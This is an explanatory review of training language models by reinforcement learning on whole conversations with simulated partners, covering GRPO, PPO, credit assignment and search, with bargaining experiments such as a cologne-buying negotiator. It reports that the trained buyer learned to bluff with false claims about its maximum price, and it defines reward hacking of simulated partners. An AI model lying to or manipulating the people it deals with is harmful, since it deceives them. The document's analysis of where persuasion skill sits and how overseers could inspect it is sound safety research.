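# Training language models on whole conversations with simulated partners, and whether this teaches them social strategy

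## What it means to train a model on whole conversations

Reinforcement learning on whole conversations trains a language model using a score that depends on how each conversation ends, such as whether the parties struck a deal, who won a game, or whether somebody changed their mind. The other party is usually a second language model, because training takes far more conversations than people could cheaply supply. In earlier negotiating and game-playing systems, a separate program often planned ahead and chose the move, and the language model put it into words. Training on outcomes might build that ability to plan ahead into the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it is hard to establish whether it does.

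In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one language model haggle with another over a bottle of cologne. The list price was $70. The buyer had instructions to pay no more than $56, the seller's cost was $23.24, and neither knew the other's figure. Before training, the buyer opened at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted. After training, the same model opened at $10, saying it had a tight budget. The seller refused and said it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30, falsely claiming it could go no higher. They settled at $30.

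The $10 bid led the seller to name $30, a figure it had no reason to mention to someone already offering $50, and the rest of the haggling stayed close to $30. Taken alone, $10 is a poor offer because it is below the seller's cost and has no chance of acceptance, while $50 looks sensible and polite. The untrained buyer's remark about its maximum was honest and cooperative, but it cost the buyer every dollar it might have saved. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) describes how an utterance with no immediate benefit can help later, either by eliciting information or by changing the other party's disposition. The $10 bid plausibly did some of both.

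### Learning from how it ends

Reinforcement learning is repeated trial and adjustment. The model in training is the policy, a rule that picks the next utterance given the conversation so far. An episode is one complete conversation, from first utterance to final outcome. The reward is a number that measures how well the episode went, and the model is not told what it should have said. A training program runs many episodes, compares their rewards, and adjusts the model's weights so that utterances in high-scoring episodes become more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with new episodes from the adjusted policy.

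For the cologne buyer, the reward was the share of the gap between the two private limits that the buyer kept. Paying $56, the buyer's limit, earned zero, as did leaving without a deal. Paying $30 earned (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. A bid above the buyer's limit ended the episode with a score of −1. This is an outcome reward, which is given once, at the end. It is also a verifiable reward, because a fixed rule can compute it from the price. Many conversations have no verifiable reward. For example, no fixed rule can determine whether an apology mended a friendship. In such cases, researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads the conversation and scores it.

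Training on whole conversations differs from two older methods, imitation and rewarding single replies. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example dialogues. It can pick up how negotiators talk, but Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *One Model, All Roles* that the demonstrations are fixed, so training never exposes the model to the consequences of a different reply. Developers commonly reward single replies when they train on human ratings. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model can draft a good introduction and a good conclusion, and earn a high score for each, without producing a coherent article. Asking the user whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would help the article more, though it adds no text.

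So a model can score well on each turn and still produce a poor result. Wu and colleagues tested this on document editing by scoring each reply by how well the next one to three simulated turns went. Models trained on those scores produced better documents, with less text to read and more engagement, than models trained on scores for the reply alone.

The simplest reward for a whole conversation stays at zero until a target outcome occurs, such as the purchase in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025). Other designs also penalize length. The reward in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) combines success at the task with a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages.

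The drawback of rewarding a whole conversation is that one number covers perhaps a dozen utterances, so it gives little information about each. Working out how much each utterance contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment. Some methods use a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given point in the conversation. Others use a process reward, a score for each utterance. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses process rewards because the quality of a single utterance is only loosely tied to social success. A misleading claim, for example, may help close a deal. A judge model reads the finished episode and divides the credit among its utterances. The method then trains the policy one utterance at a time, on scores learned from those judgments. Rewarding replies and rewarding conversations therefore overlap, and the important difference is whether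 a reply's score reflects what came after it.

### The partner, and what it hides

A simulated partner is a language model that plays the other party in training, sometimes a user who wants help. Wu and colleagues prompted a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as a person with a goal it doesn't fully spell out. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains a dedicated user simulator, then freezes its weights and trains the assistant against it. In bargaining, the partner is more often a fixed opponent. The cologne seller ran on the same model as the untrained buyer, but only the buyer's weights changed. A third arrangement is self-play, in which copies of the same model play all the parties. Jiang and colleagues give one model every role in a conversation, each with its own persona and goal, and the model learns from all the roles at once. Its partners therefore change as it learns, as AlphaGo's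 opponent did when that Go program trained by playing itself.

Any of these partners may have weaknesses that no person has, and models readily learn to exploit them during training. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or in the simulated partner instead of doing the task better. Liu and colleagues guarded against one obvious case, a seller model mistakenly selling below cost, by using software to intercept any such reply before the buyer could profit from it.

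The partner also knows things the policy doesn't. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole board, the policy can't see much of what determines the best next utterance, such as the seller's cost, the user's real aim, or the partner's private goals, beliefs and emotions, which Yu and colleagues list. This makes conversation a partially observed decision problem, in which the policy receives only observations that depend on the true state. The usual remedy, which Hong and colleagues set out, is to treat all the utterances so far as the state, since they are the only information the policy has.

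Hidden information makes questions valuable. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues have a seller negotiate with several buyers at once through separate private channels, and each buyer has a secret budget. The seller has too few messages to bargain to the end with everyone, so each message pressing the current high bidder leaves one fewer for finding out whether a quieter buyer has more money. Untrained models tended to fix on the best early bid, while the trained seller learned to probe the other buyers.

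### Planning outside the model, strategy inside it

One way to give a language model foresight is to add an external planner, a component outside the model that chooses its moves or its strategy. The planner often uses search, simulating possible continuations before the model speaks and choosing the utterance whose continuations score best. Board games give the clearest example. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to propose chess moves and estimate their chances of winning. An outer program then used those estimates to explore lines of play. The combined system reached Grandmaster level by considering roughly a hundred to a thousand moves per decision.

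Hong and colleagues showed that a language model can plan without search by training a small separate network to forecast where a line of argument would lead. In one persuasion example, the network gave an appeal to an organization's credibility a 40% chance of reassuring the listener and a 30% chance of sounding too vague to trust. The language model used the forecast to revise its approach, but its own weights did not change. In search, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the reward signal similarly guides a single task, and the system then discards it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes a lasting change to the policy. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), divides the field in the same way, into work that uses learning to guide an outside planning process and work that uses it to change the model's own planning.

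A model has internalized strategy if it can choose utterances for their later effects without an external planner during the conversation. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines internalization strictly: a network has internalized a slow procedure built on top of it when a change to its weights lets it produce the procedure's output faster on every input. One of the paper's examples is AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network on the results of its own search. This standard cannot be applied to conversation, because nobody can check every input and a model trained on outcomes has usually had no planner to copy.

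Three things that an experimenter can observe will have to serve instead:

1. The model does well with no planner attached.
2. Adding a planner gains it little.
3. Its skill holds with partners it never met in training.

The easiest thing to show is that a model does well unaided, as the cologne buyer does with no outside module. But a model can do well and still have a lot to gain from looking ahead. Schultz and colleagues' chess model played strongly by itself and considerably better with search, so its weights held only part of what search could find. A small gain from an added planner would be stronger evidence that the weights already hold most of what planning could find, provided the task leaves room to improve and the planner is competent, since a poor planner would add little to any model.

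Requiring new partners guards against a different mistake, crediting a policy with bargaining skill when it has learned the quirks of one simulated seller. A study by Tsilivis and colleagues gives some reason to expect this problem. They trained small networks to keep a running total that wraps round like the hours on a clock, first writing out every intermediate total, then fewer and fewer of them. As the written steps were removed, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of number sequence fell. They compare this to a driver who no longer thinks about the pedals and is more prone to mistakes when conditions change. Clock arithmetic is very different from haggling, so this is little more than a warning. A lower score with a new partner is also not necessarily a failure, because the new partner may be harder to beat. The cologne buyer's average reward fell by about half against a stronger seller it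 had never met, but so did that of the best untrained buyer.

A model can pass all three tests in more than one way. Its strategy may be a stored habit, such as a low opening bid that has worked so often that the policy produces it directly. Or the model may plan afresh each time, writing out options and likely replies in private reasoning before it speaks. Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their chess model to write a whole search tree as text within a single call, and it played better when it had room to write more search. Both habit and planning count as internalized because neither needs an outside component, but they should fail differently. A habit takes little compute but may break in unfamiliar situations. Planning takes more time, and it suffers if someone cuts the reasoning short.

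Telling them apart is awkward. Yu and colleagues deliberately left written reasoning out of their social agent, which makes it the natural candidate for stored habit. Yet the absence of written reasoning doesn't prove the absence of planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with no planner attached. The researchers could decode plans for the board from its internal activity, and these seemed to form in a search-like way. (Sokoban has fixed rules and nobody to persuade, so the result shows only that such a thing can happen.)

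Written reasoning doesn't prove that a model is planning, either. The cologne buyer wrote a private note before each utterance, and the software removed the note before the seller saw the message. Before bidding $25, the buyer noted that it would try $28 next if the seller refused. The seller refused, but the buyer bid $30. We can't tell from one transcript whether the seller's price of $35 prompted a sensible change of plan or the note had little effect on the bid.

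### Why it matters where the planning sits

For people who study dangerous persuasion, it matters whether a system's ability to talk people into things they would otherwise refuse comes from an external planner or from the model's weights. An overseer can read what an external planner computes (Hong and colleagues' forecasts are in plain language), limit how far ahead it looks, or remove it and keep the ordinary model. An overseer can't do the same with a skill in the weights. Every copy of the model has that skill, including copies whose owners didn't ask for it, and removing it requires retraining that may not work. Planning in a written scratchpad falls in between, because an overseer can read the text but can't detach the ability that produces it. If this argument is right, developers should prefer to put long-range strategy in visible external components, and be sparing with training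 that rewards a model for getting its way.

The argument is much weaker if composite systems are easy to build, and they may well be. Hong and colleagues' forecaster is a network with only two hidden layers, trained on records of earlier conversations that didn't have to be skilful. It steers a commercial model through the ordinary programming interface, without access to the weights. Someone who wanted to build a manipulative system could do the same, and a developer's care in keeping strategy out of the weights would hardly slow them down. Removing a planner also helps only when the person in charge of it wants it gone. The distinction matters more for accidents, because a planner is present only if somebody attached it, whereas a model that learned persuasion in training may use that skill on people whose service provider never asked for it and doesn't know it is there.

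## How a final outcome trains each utterance, and why that could replace search

An external planner works during the conversation, whereas training on outcomes has to do the equivalent work beforehand. It uses one score at the end of an episode to change the probability of every utterance that led to it. The methods come from general reinforcement learning, and researchers developed most of them on games, simulated robots and mathematics problems before anyone applied them to dialogue.

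### The objective in symbols

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) treats social dialogue as a decision problem. The state, s, contains the policy's private goal, the scenario, the personas and all the utterances so far. It includes the goal because a buyer who can pay $56 should reply differently to the same history than one who can pay only $30. The action, a, is the next utterance. The partner then replies, and the new state, s′, is the old one with both utterances added. The new state is uncertain because the partner has a hidden goal and may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

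The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards after each of the policy's n utterances, E means the average over many conversations, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. With a pure outcome reward, every term except the last is zero. If γ is 1 and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J is the success rate. A smaller γ favors quick results. If γ is 0.9, a deal closed on the tenth utterance counts for only 0.39 when discounted back to the first, so a patient strategy has to succeed much more often than a hasty one to score as high.

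Three further quantities do most of the work. The value function V(s) is the average reward still to come from state s if the policy carries on as usual. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average with the next utterance fixed as a. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an utterance measures how much better it is than what the policy would ordinarily say at that point. The state value, action value and advantage all depend on the partner as well as the policy, so an utterance that has a high value with one partner may have a low value with another.

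*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains why the advantage is the natural quantity to train on. For each utterance, the training program finds the direction to move the weights that makes the utterance more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage. Better-than-usual utterances become more probable and worse-than-usual ones less probable. The raw reward would give the same update on average, because subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state doesn't change the average. The probabilities of all possible utterances must sum to one, so a uniform push on all of them cancels out. But the raw reward makes the updates much noisier. If every conversation earns between 8 and 10 points, training on raw rewards pushes up the probability of everything the policy says, and the useful information is in the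 small differences between the pushes.

Nobody can observe the true advantage, so training methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### One score for the whole conversation

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, estimates the advantage by comparison. The policy plays out several episodes from the same starting point, and each episode's reward R becomes

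A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four conversations with the same seller earn payoffs of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes have an advantage of +1 and the two failures −1. Every utterance in a successful conversation receives the full +1, as does every token (a word fragment, which the model generates one at a time). The exact figure depends on the formula for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by the number of conversations, n, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives ±1, while dividing by n − 1 gives about ±0.87.

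GRPO is attractive because it doesn't need a learned value function, which is usually another network about as large as the policy. Instead, it needs more episodes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. Sampling that many takes little compute when each answer is one block of text, but more when each sample is a full conversation with a second model.

The normalization also has side effects. If all the conversations in a group end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This could easily happen if the simulated seller is very stubborn or very compliant. Normalization also gives rare results more weight. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of about +2.65, whereas four successes get +1 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward questions that the model nearly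 always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

The larger problem for conversation is that every utterance gets the same credit. A buyer might reveal its maximum price halfway through and still get a bargain because the seller happens to be in a hurry. The blunder then receives the same +1 as the shrewd opening bid. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". GRPO is still right on average, because buyers who reveal their maximum will do worse over many conversations, and the blunder will receive more negative scores than positive ones. But training needs enough conversations for that pattern to emerge.

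The number of conversations needed to train on final outcomes depends on the proportion of utterances that matter. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) divide turns into critical ones, where the choice of action changes the likely outcome, and routine ones, where it doesn't. They prove that under GRPO, routine turns add noise but nothing to the average update. A method that scored each turn with a perfect value function would give routine turns a score of zero. Its signal-to-noise ratio would exceed GRPO's by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ, where ρ is the fraction of turns that are critical. If ρ falls to a quarter of its value, this factor doubles. In a toy environment where they could set ρ exactly, this law accounted for 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range.

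So the case against uniform credit depends on the kind of conversation. In haggling over one price, nearly every message contains a figure that affects the result, and GRPO may lose little by crediting them all equally. A long persuasion attempt with greetings, small talk and one decisive appeal is much closer to the case where uniform credit works badly. The theoretical gain from a value function is an upper limit, because it assumes the function is perfect. Pernot and Retault find that an imperfect one helps only while the variance of its errors stays below ρ, so it must be most accurate in the conversations where it could help most.

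### Credit turn by turn

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the main alternative. It trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to judge each utterance by how much the prospects changed. The simplest estimate of the advantage is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the reward received at turn t, plus the value of the state that followed, minus the value of the state before. Suppose a conversation of three utterances ends in success, worth 1, and γ is 1. If the value function estimates a 0.5 chance of success before the first utterance, 0.7 before the second and 0.6 before the third, the first utterance gets 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, the second 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the third 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. PPO can therefore discourage a mistake in a conversation that went well. The credits add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial estimate of 0.5.

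The −0.1 may reflect an unlucky reply to a good question rather than a mistake in the second utterance, because the estimate of 0.6 comes after the partner's reply. If the value function is accurate, this luck averages out over many conversations. The training program fits the value function by regression, comparing each prediction with the reward that followed and adjusting the network to reduce the squared error.

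An inaccurate value function is more serious, because its errors don't average out. Generalized advantage estimation, which the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues analyzes, lets researchers choose how far to trust it. The method adds later credits to earlier ones with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the one-step credit counts. At 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and each utterance receives the final result minus the value of the state in which the policy spoke. The credits for the three-utterance conversation under different values of λ are as follows, with the GRPO scores from the group of four for comparison.

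| Method | First utterance | Second utterance | Third utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.40 |
| PPO, λ = 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | +0.47 | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

The second utterance's score rises from slightly bad to fairly good as λ increases, because it depends less on the estimate of 0.6 and more on the eventual success. At λ = 1 the score is right on average however poor the value function is, but it is noisy because it depends on everything that happened later. Lower settings reduce the noise but add bias from the value function's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias more dangerous than the noise, since extra data can't remove it and training may settle on a poor policy. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for their dialogues, which puts most of the weight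 on what actually happened.

PPO also limits how far each batch of conversations can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the probability of an action under the updated policy with its probability when the policy took it. They maximize

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

With ε at 0.2, making a good action more likely brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. This lets the program reuse a batch several times without wrecking the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Standard GRPO uses the same clipping, so the two methods differ in how they estimate the advantage.

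### Turns, then tokens

A language model produces an utterance token by token, and the usual software treats each token as a separate action. That works for a single answer, where each new state is the old one with a token added. In a conversation, the state grows by one token at a time while the model speaks, then jumps by a whole message when the partner replies. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that mixing these two kinds of step pushes the value function toward an average of both, which makes its estimates less accurate. They instead treat the entire utterance as one action and estimate values only when the model is about to speak.

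They tested this on web shopping and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on both, while PPO was more stable, particularly in the turn-level version. They attribute GRPO's difficulty to the environment's responses, which add randomness that is absent when a model gives a single answer, and to turns contributing unequally to the result. Both reasons also apply to conversation with a partner, although neither task involved one.

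When each utterance is treated as one action, clipping is much more restrictive than when it is applied to individual tokens. An utterance's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the utterance becomes about 64% more likely, far beyond the 20% limit. Li and colleagues mention a geometric average over tokens as one way to stabilize the ratio.

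Jiang and colleagues, whose single model plays every role in a conversation, estimate advantages at two levels. At the upper level, each turn is one step. The last turn receives the final reward, and generalized advantage estimation carries it back through the earlier turns, using the value at each turn's last token as the value of that turn. At the lower level, each turn's advantage becomes a pseudo-reward at the end of that turn, and a second round of generalized advantage estimation spreads it over the turn's tokens. Credit therefore reaches a token in the first message through that turn's advantage, without passing through every token of the conversation. Wang and colleagues use only the upper level and give all the tokens in an utterance the same advantage. The two-level version can in principle credit the words that named a price differently from the pleasantries around them, if the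 value function distinguishes them.

Jiang and colleagues had another reason to avoid GRPO. It compares the episodes in a group as independent attempts at the same task, but in their setup the parallel samples are the participants in one conversation. A buyer's gain may be the seller's loss, so comparing their scores wouldn't show whether either had done well for its role.

### Why the group average is a poor yardstick

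Even with independent episodes, GRPO scores every utterance against the same group average. This is reasonable at the opening, because all the conversations start from the same place. By the fourth turn, one conversation may be close to agreement while another is close to breaking down. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared baseline adds noise at that point, which a value function would remove.

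Suppose the policy has reached a state from which it succeeds 90% of the time, in a group whose average success rate is 50%. Its next utterance scores +0.5 against the group average if the conversation succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, so the squared score is always 0.25. The same utterance scored against the state's own value of 0.9 gets +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, so the average squared score is 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is (0.9 − 0.5)², the squared gap between the state's value and the group average. Nearly two-thirds of the squared score under the group baseline therefore comes from the conversation already being in good shape. This adds noise to the training update but doesn't change its average direction, which is the same with either baseline.

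The general result has the same form. With b for the group baseline and U for the direction that makes the chosen utterance more likely, the additional noise is

Δ = sum over turns of E[‖U‖² × (V(s) − b)²]

This can never be negative, and it is zero only where the baseline matches the value of every state that matters. The derivation relies on the approximations that noise in different turns is uncorrelated and that the size of U is not systematically related to how surprising the outcome is. Wang and colleagues also analyze a version of GRPO that normalizes each turn's reward and sums the rewards still to come, with b shrinking as fewer turns remain. For a single final reward, b is the average outcome, but the same argument applies.

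Errors in PPO's learned value function add noise, and GRPO does better when that noise exceeds Δ. The relative gap between the two methods also doesn't have to widen as conversations get longer, because PPO's own noise grows too. In the one direct comparison that Wang and colleagues report, with the same rewards for both methods, PPO reached its social goals more often. *GEAR* (2026) describes GRPO's estimate as low-variance and stable, but criticizes its uniform credit. The two accounts are probably compatible, because subtracting a group average removes much of the noise in raw rewards, and an accurate value function can remove more.

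Other methods try to get a better baseline without a value function. *TRCA* (2026) describes two, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which look for states that several episodes share and compare what happened afterwards in each episode. This suits tasks on a website, where many episodes pass through the same page. Two conversations rarely contain the same words for more than a turn or two, so matching states would be scarce without a good way to treat similar histories as equal.

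A more direct solution is to create the matching states. *GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) stops a conversation at a chosen turn and copies its history into several branches. The policy generates a fresh reply in each branch, and every branch then runs to the end against a fixed opponent. The outcomes determine the credit for those fresh replies only. Because the replies share the same history, the group's average outcome estimates the value of that state. This requires several continuations for each utterance trained. The method is very nearly a search, since it tries different replies, simulates what follows, and compares the results, but it does this during training and uses the results to change the weights.

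### What an exact value would make unnecessary

The formal link between training and search is the Bellman equation, which Hong and colleagues use to define the best achievable action value, Q∗:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)]

In words, the value of saying a now is any immediate reward plus the average value of the situations that may follow, assuming the best utterance in each. The same equation gives the value of those later utterances, and so on until the conversation ends. Q∗ therefore already accounts for every continuation, so a policy that always picks the utterance with the highest Q∗ makes the same choice as an exhaustive search to the end of the conversation, without simulating any continuations.

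Suppose a negotiator can open with a blunt demand, which succeeds 40% of the time. Or it can first ask a question that reveals whether the partner is flexible. Half of partners are, and with them a suitable follow-up succeeds 90% of the time. With the inflexible half, the best follow-up succeeds 20% of the time. The question is worth

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

or 55%, even though asking it wins nothing immediately. A search program discovers this by simulating the question, the possible answers and the follow-ups, and it repeats the work in every new conversation. A trained policy can simply have a strong tendency to ask first, because that tendency led to more success in training. Strictly, the figure of 55% belongs to the value function, which the policy no longer needs once training is over. The policy's own weights hold only the preference that the figure produced.

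That preference can emerge from outcomes alone. If the policy opens with each option half the time, its average success rate is 47.5%, so the question has an average advantage of +0.075 and the demand −0.075. These advantages are small compared with the randomness of individual results. The gap between 55% and 40% would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 90 conversations of each kind. An accurate value function helps by scoring the question as soon as the partner answers, giving it +0.425 if the partner is flexible and −0.275 if not. The average is still +0.075, but the variance is about half as large because the score no longer depends on whether the follow-up worked.

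But PPO's value function estimates how well the current policy will do, while Q∗ assumes the best possible play from then on. If a policy asks the question but then makes the same blunt demand whatever the answer, the question is worth no more than the demand alone, about 40%, so training doesn't reinforce asking it. The question becomes worth asking only after the policy has happened to try different follow-ups and learned which suits which partner. Training can work backward in this way from the follow-ups to the question, but it may take a very long time if the policy seldom asks questions or always reacts to the answers in the same way. A search that tries several follow-ups can find the question and how to use the answer at the same time.

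Search can also choose badly, because real programs don't examine every continuation. If a program simulated each opening 30 times, with the right follow-ups, it would still choose the inferior demand about one time in eight. With five simulations of each, it would do so about a third of the time. Training can spread its computation over many thousands of conversations, and the model can then reuse the result without running new simulations. Hong and colleagues' agent, which uses a learned value function, took about 5 seconds per decision on a shopping task, compared with 46 for a system that ran 30 simulations. In Avalon, a game of hidden identities, the figures were 6 seconds and 62. These results show that a learned value function can replace search, but not that the policy has internalized anything, because this value function is a separate network.

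### When the partner is different

The numbers in the worked example apply to one particular population of partners. Suppose the policy now meets new people, 60% of whom walk out when questioned, and that flexible and inflexible people are equally likely to leave. The question can succeed only with the 40% who stay, so its success rate falls to 0.4 × 0.55 = 22%. The value learned in training is still 55%, so the policy keeps asking, even though the blunt demand would succeed 40% of the time. Asking stops being the better option once about 27% of people walk out.

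Search recomputes the value in each conversation, but it relies on a model of the partner. It can adapt where a stored strategy fails only if that model is accurate. If the model includes the 60% who leave, the program estimates 22% and makes the demand. If the program uses the simulator that trained the policy, where nobody leaves, it estimates 55% and asks the question. Running more simulations would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Chess programs have less of this problem because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move, whereas a person's reaction to a question isn't fixed by rules.

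Search has an advantage once somebody notices that the partner model is wrong. An operator who sees people leaving can correct the model, and search will use the corrected version in its next decision, whereas a trained policy needs new training episodes with corrected partners.

A stored strategy can also vary with the partner, because the policy receives the whole history and can learn to ask some people and not others. If training had included impatient partners whose first messages reliably showed their impatience, the policy could have learned to question the 40% who would stay and make the demand to everyone else. It would then succeed 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 46% of the time (assuming the demand works equally well on both groups), which is better than using either opening on everybody. This depends on whether the training partners varied in the ways that real people do. Wang and colleagues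 report as a limitation that their trained models are still rigid when the opponent makes unexpected moves, which is what one would expect if the training partners hadn't varied enough.

### Using search as a teacher

Training and search can also work together, with search finding better moves during training and the policy learning to make them unaided. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this expert iteration. They developed it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The procedure is a loop:

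1. The current network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. In each position, a search program looks ahead and works out which moves are strong.
3. The network trains to imitate the search program's choices.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searching, which makes the search stronger, and the loop starts again.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the benefit of search as improving the policy by several steps of lookahead at once, whereas the ordinary method improves it by one. This addresses the problem that a question can be worthless until the policy is able to use the answer. The search can try the question together with a suitable follow-up, and the policy can learn both from the same demonstration.

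Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of imitation, in which the program runs many complete conversations, keeps those with the highest rewards, and trains the policy on every turn of them. The negotiator would learn the better opening slowly this way, assuming that it already handles the follow-ups well and copies its training examples faithfully. If it starts by asking the question half the time, questions open 58% of the successful conversations, since 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40) = 0.58. After a second round the share is 65%, and it takes seven rounds to pass 90%. Successes from the blunt demand stay in the training set throughout, because the filter selects conversations only by their final reward. An accurate search would label the question as the better opening every time, and the policy could learn it in a single round.

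In Hex, a network trained on a search program's choices learned to play about as well as the program without searching. The program ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, and the network won 87 of 162 games against it. Anthony and colleagues got a stronger network by training it to imitate the search's full distribution over moves instead of only its top choice, since this penalizes the network less for confusing two moves of nearly equal merit. Training on the full distribution should also suit conversation, where there are usually many acceptable things to say.

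The network passes the first of the three tests for internalized strategy, doing well with no planner attached, but apparently not the second. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide a new search, the combination beat the original search program in 97% of games, whereas doubling the original program's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. Although the network had learned roughly everything the old planner could do, adding a new planner still helped a great deal, as it did for Schultz and colleagues' chess model.

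Researchers have carried the idea over to dialogue, where search is less reliable than it was in Hex, because the Hex program searched with the exact rules of the game. Anthony and colleagues credit search with keeping the network from overfitting to its current opponent, because the program considers several responses to each move. A dialogue system can also sample several replies, but if they all come from one simulator, they share its flaws. If no simulated partner ever walked out, the search would choose the question every time, and the policy would learn to ask it from demonstrations that showed no sign of a problem. Dropping the search after training would remove the only component in which an operator could have corrected the mistake.

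## Bargaining experiments, where the payoff can be counted

Haggling over a price is the simplest setting for this kind of training, because arithmetic can score the outcome without a judge model.

### What the reward measures

For the buyer that haggled over cologne, Liu and colleagues score a completed deal as

R = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

The buyer's reward is the budget minus the price, divided by the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost, which economists call the surplus. With a budget of 50, a cost of 30 and a price of 35, the reward is 0.75. Dividing by the surplus puts all products on one scale, so keeping half the surplus on a paperback earns as much as keeping half on a television. A bid above the budget or a message in the wrong format earns −1.

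For some products the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so no price suits both. A buyer who buys anyway always receives the maximum penalty of −1, although the paper describes the penalty as graded between −1 and 0. With a budget of 30 and a cost of 50, for example, the lowest price open to the seller is 50, which gives (30 − 50) / 20 = −1. Any higher price gives a lower number, which the program raises to −1. The buyer therefore always does better by leaving, which earns zero.

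The scoring program also has to separate real offers from other mentions of a price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out that a price mentioned in free conversation might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their negotiators therefore make offers through a separate command. The cologne buyer's messages also separated talk from formal actions, such as a bid of $25.

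The payoff can also be calculated when the parties negotiate more than a single price. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), sellers negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, and each side privately cares more about some terms than others. The seller's reward is its total score across the terms, weighted by its own priorities, minus small penalties for malformed messages and for prolonging the negotiation.

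All these rewards depend on numbers that only a simulation supplies. The buyer's formula uses the seller's cost, which the researchers know because they chose it. A buyer in a real shop could work out how much less than its budget it had paid, but not what share of the surplus it had kept without knowing the seller's cost.

### How the buyer learned to haggle

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, as both the buyer and the seller. They trained on 802 products from Amazon listings and kept another 128 for testing. At each training step the buyer haggled over 64 products, eight times each, and GRPO compared the eight results for the same product. Sixty steps make about 31,000 conversations, each with at most six messages from the buyer. They gave the buyer no examples of good haggling.

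The buyer's behavior went through four phases. In the first 12 steps, its opening bids fell steeply from close to its budget. Between steps 12 and 20, it opened so low that sellers kept refusing. Conversations grew longer, the deal rate reached its lowest point, and the average reward stalled because the many failures cancelled out a few excellent deals. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer opened a little higher and the deal rate recovered. After that, its opening bids fell again, but it still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

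Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion, because low bids had stopped driving sellers away, conversations grew longer, and the transcripts contain lines such as "I can go no higher." No experiment in the study separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the prices offered, although the message format would make that easy. The evidence on length is also unclear. They report in the main text that conversations lengthened in the last phase, but in the appendix they report that, for products on which a deal was possible, the number of turns peaked near step 20 and then settled at a lower level.

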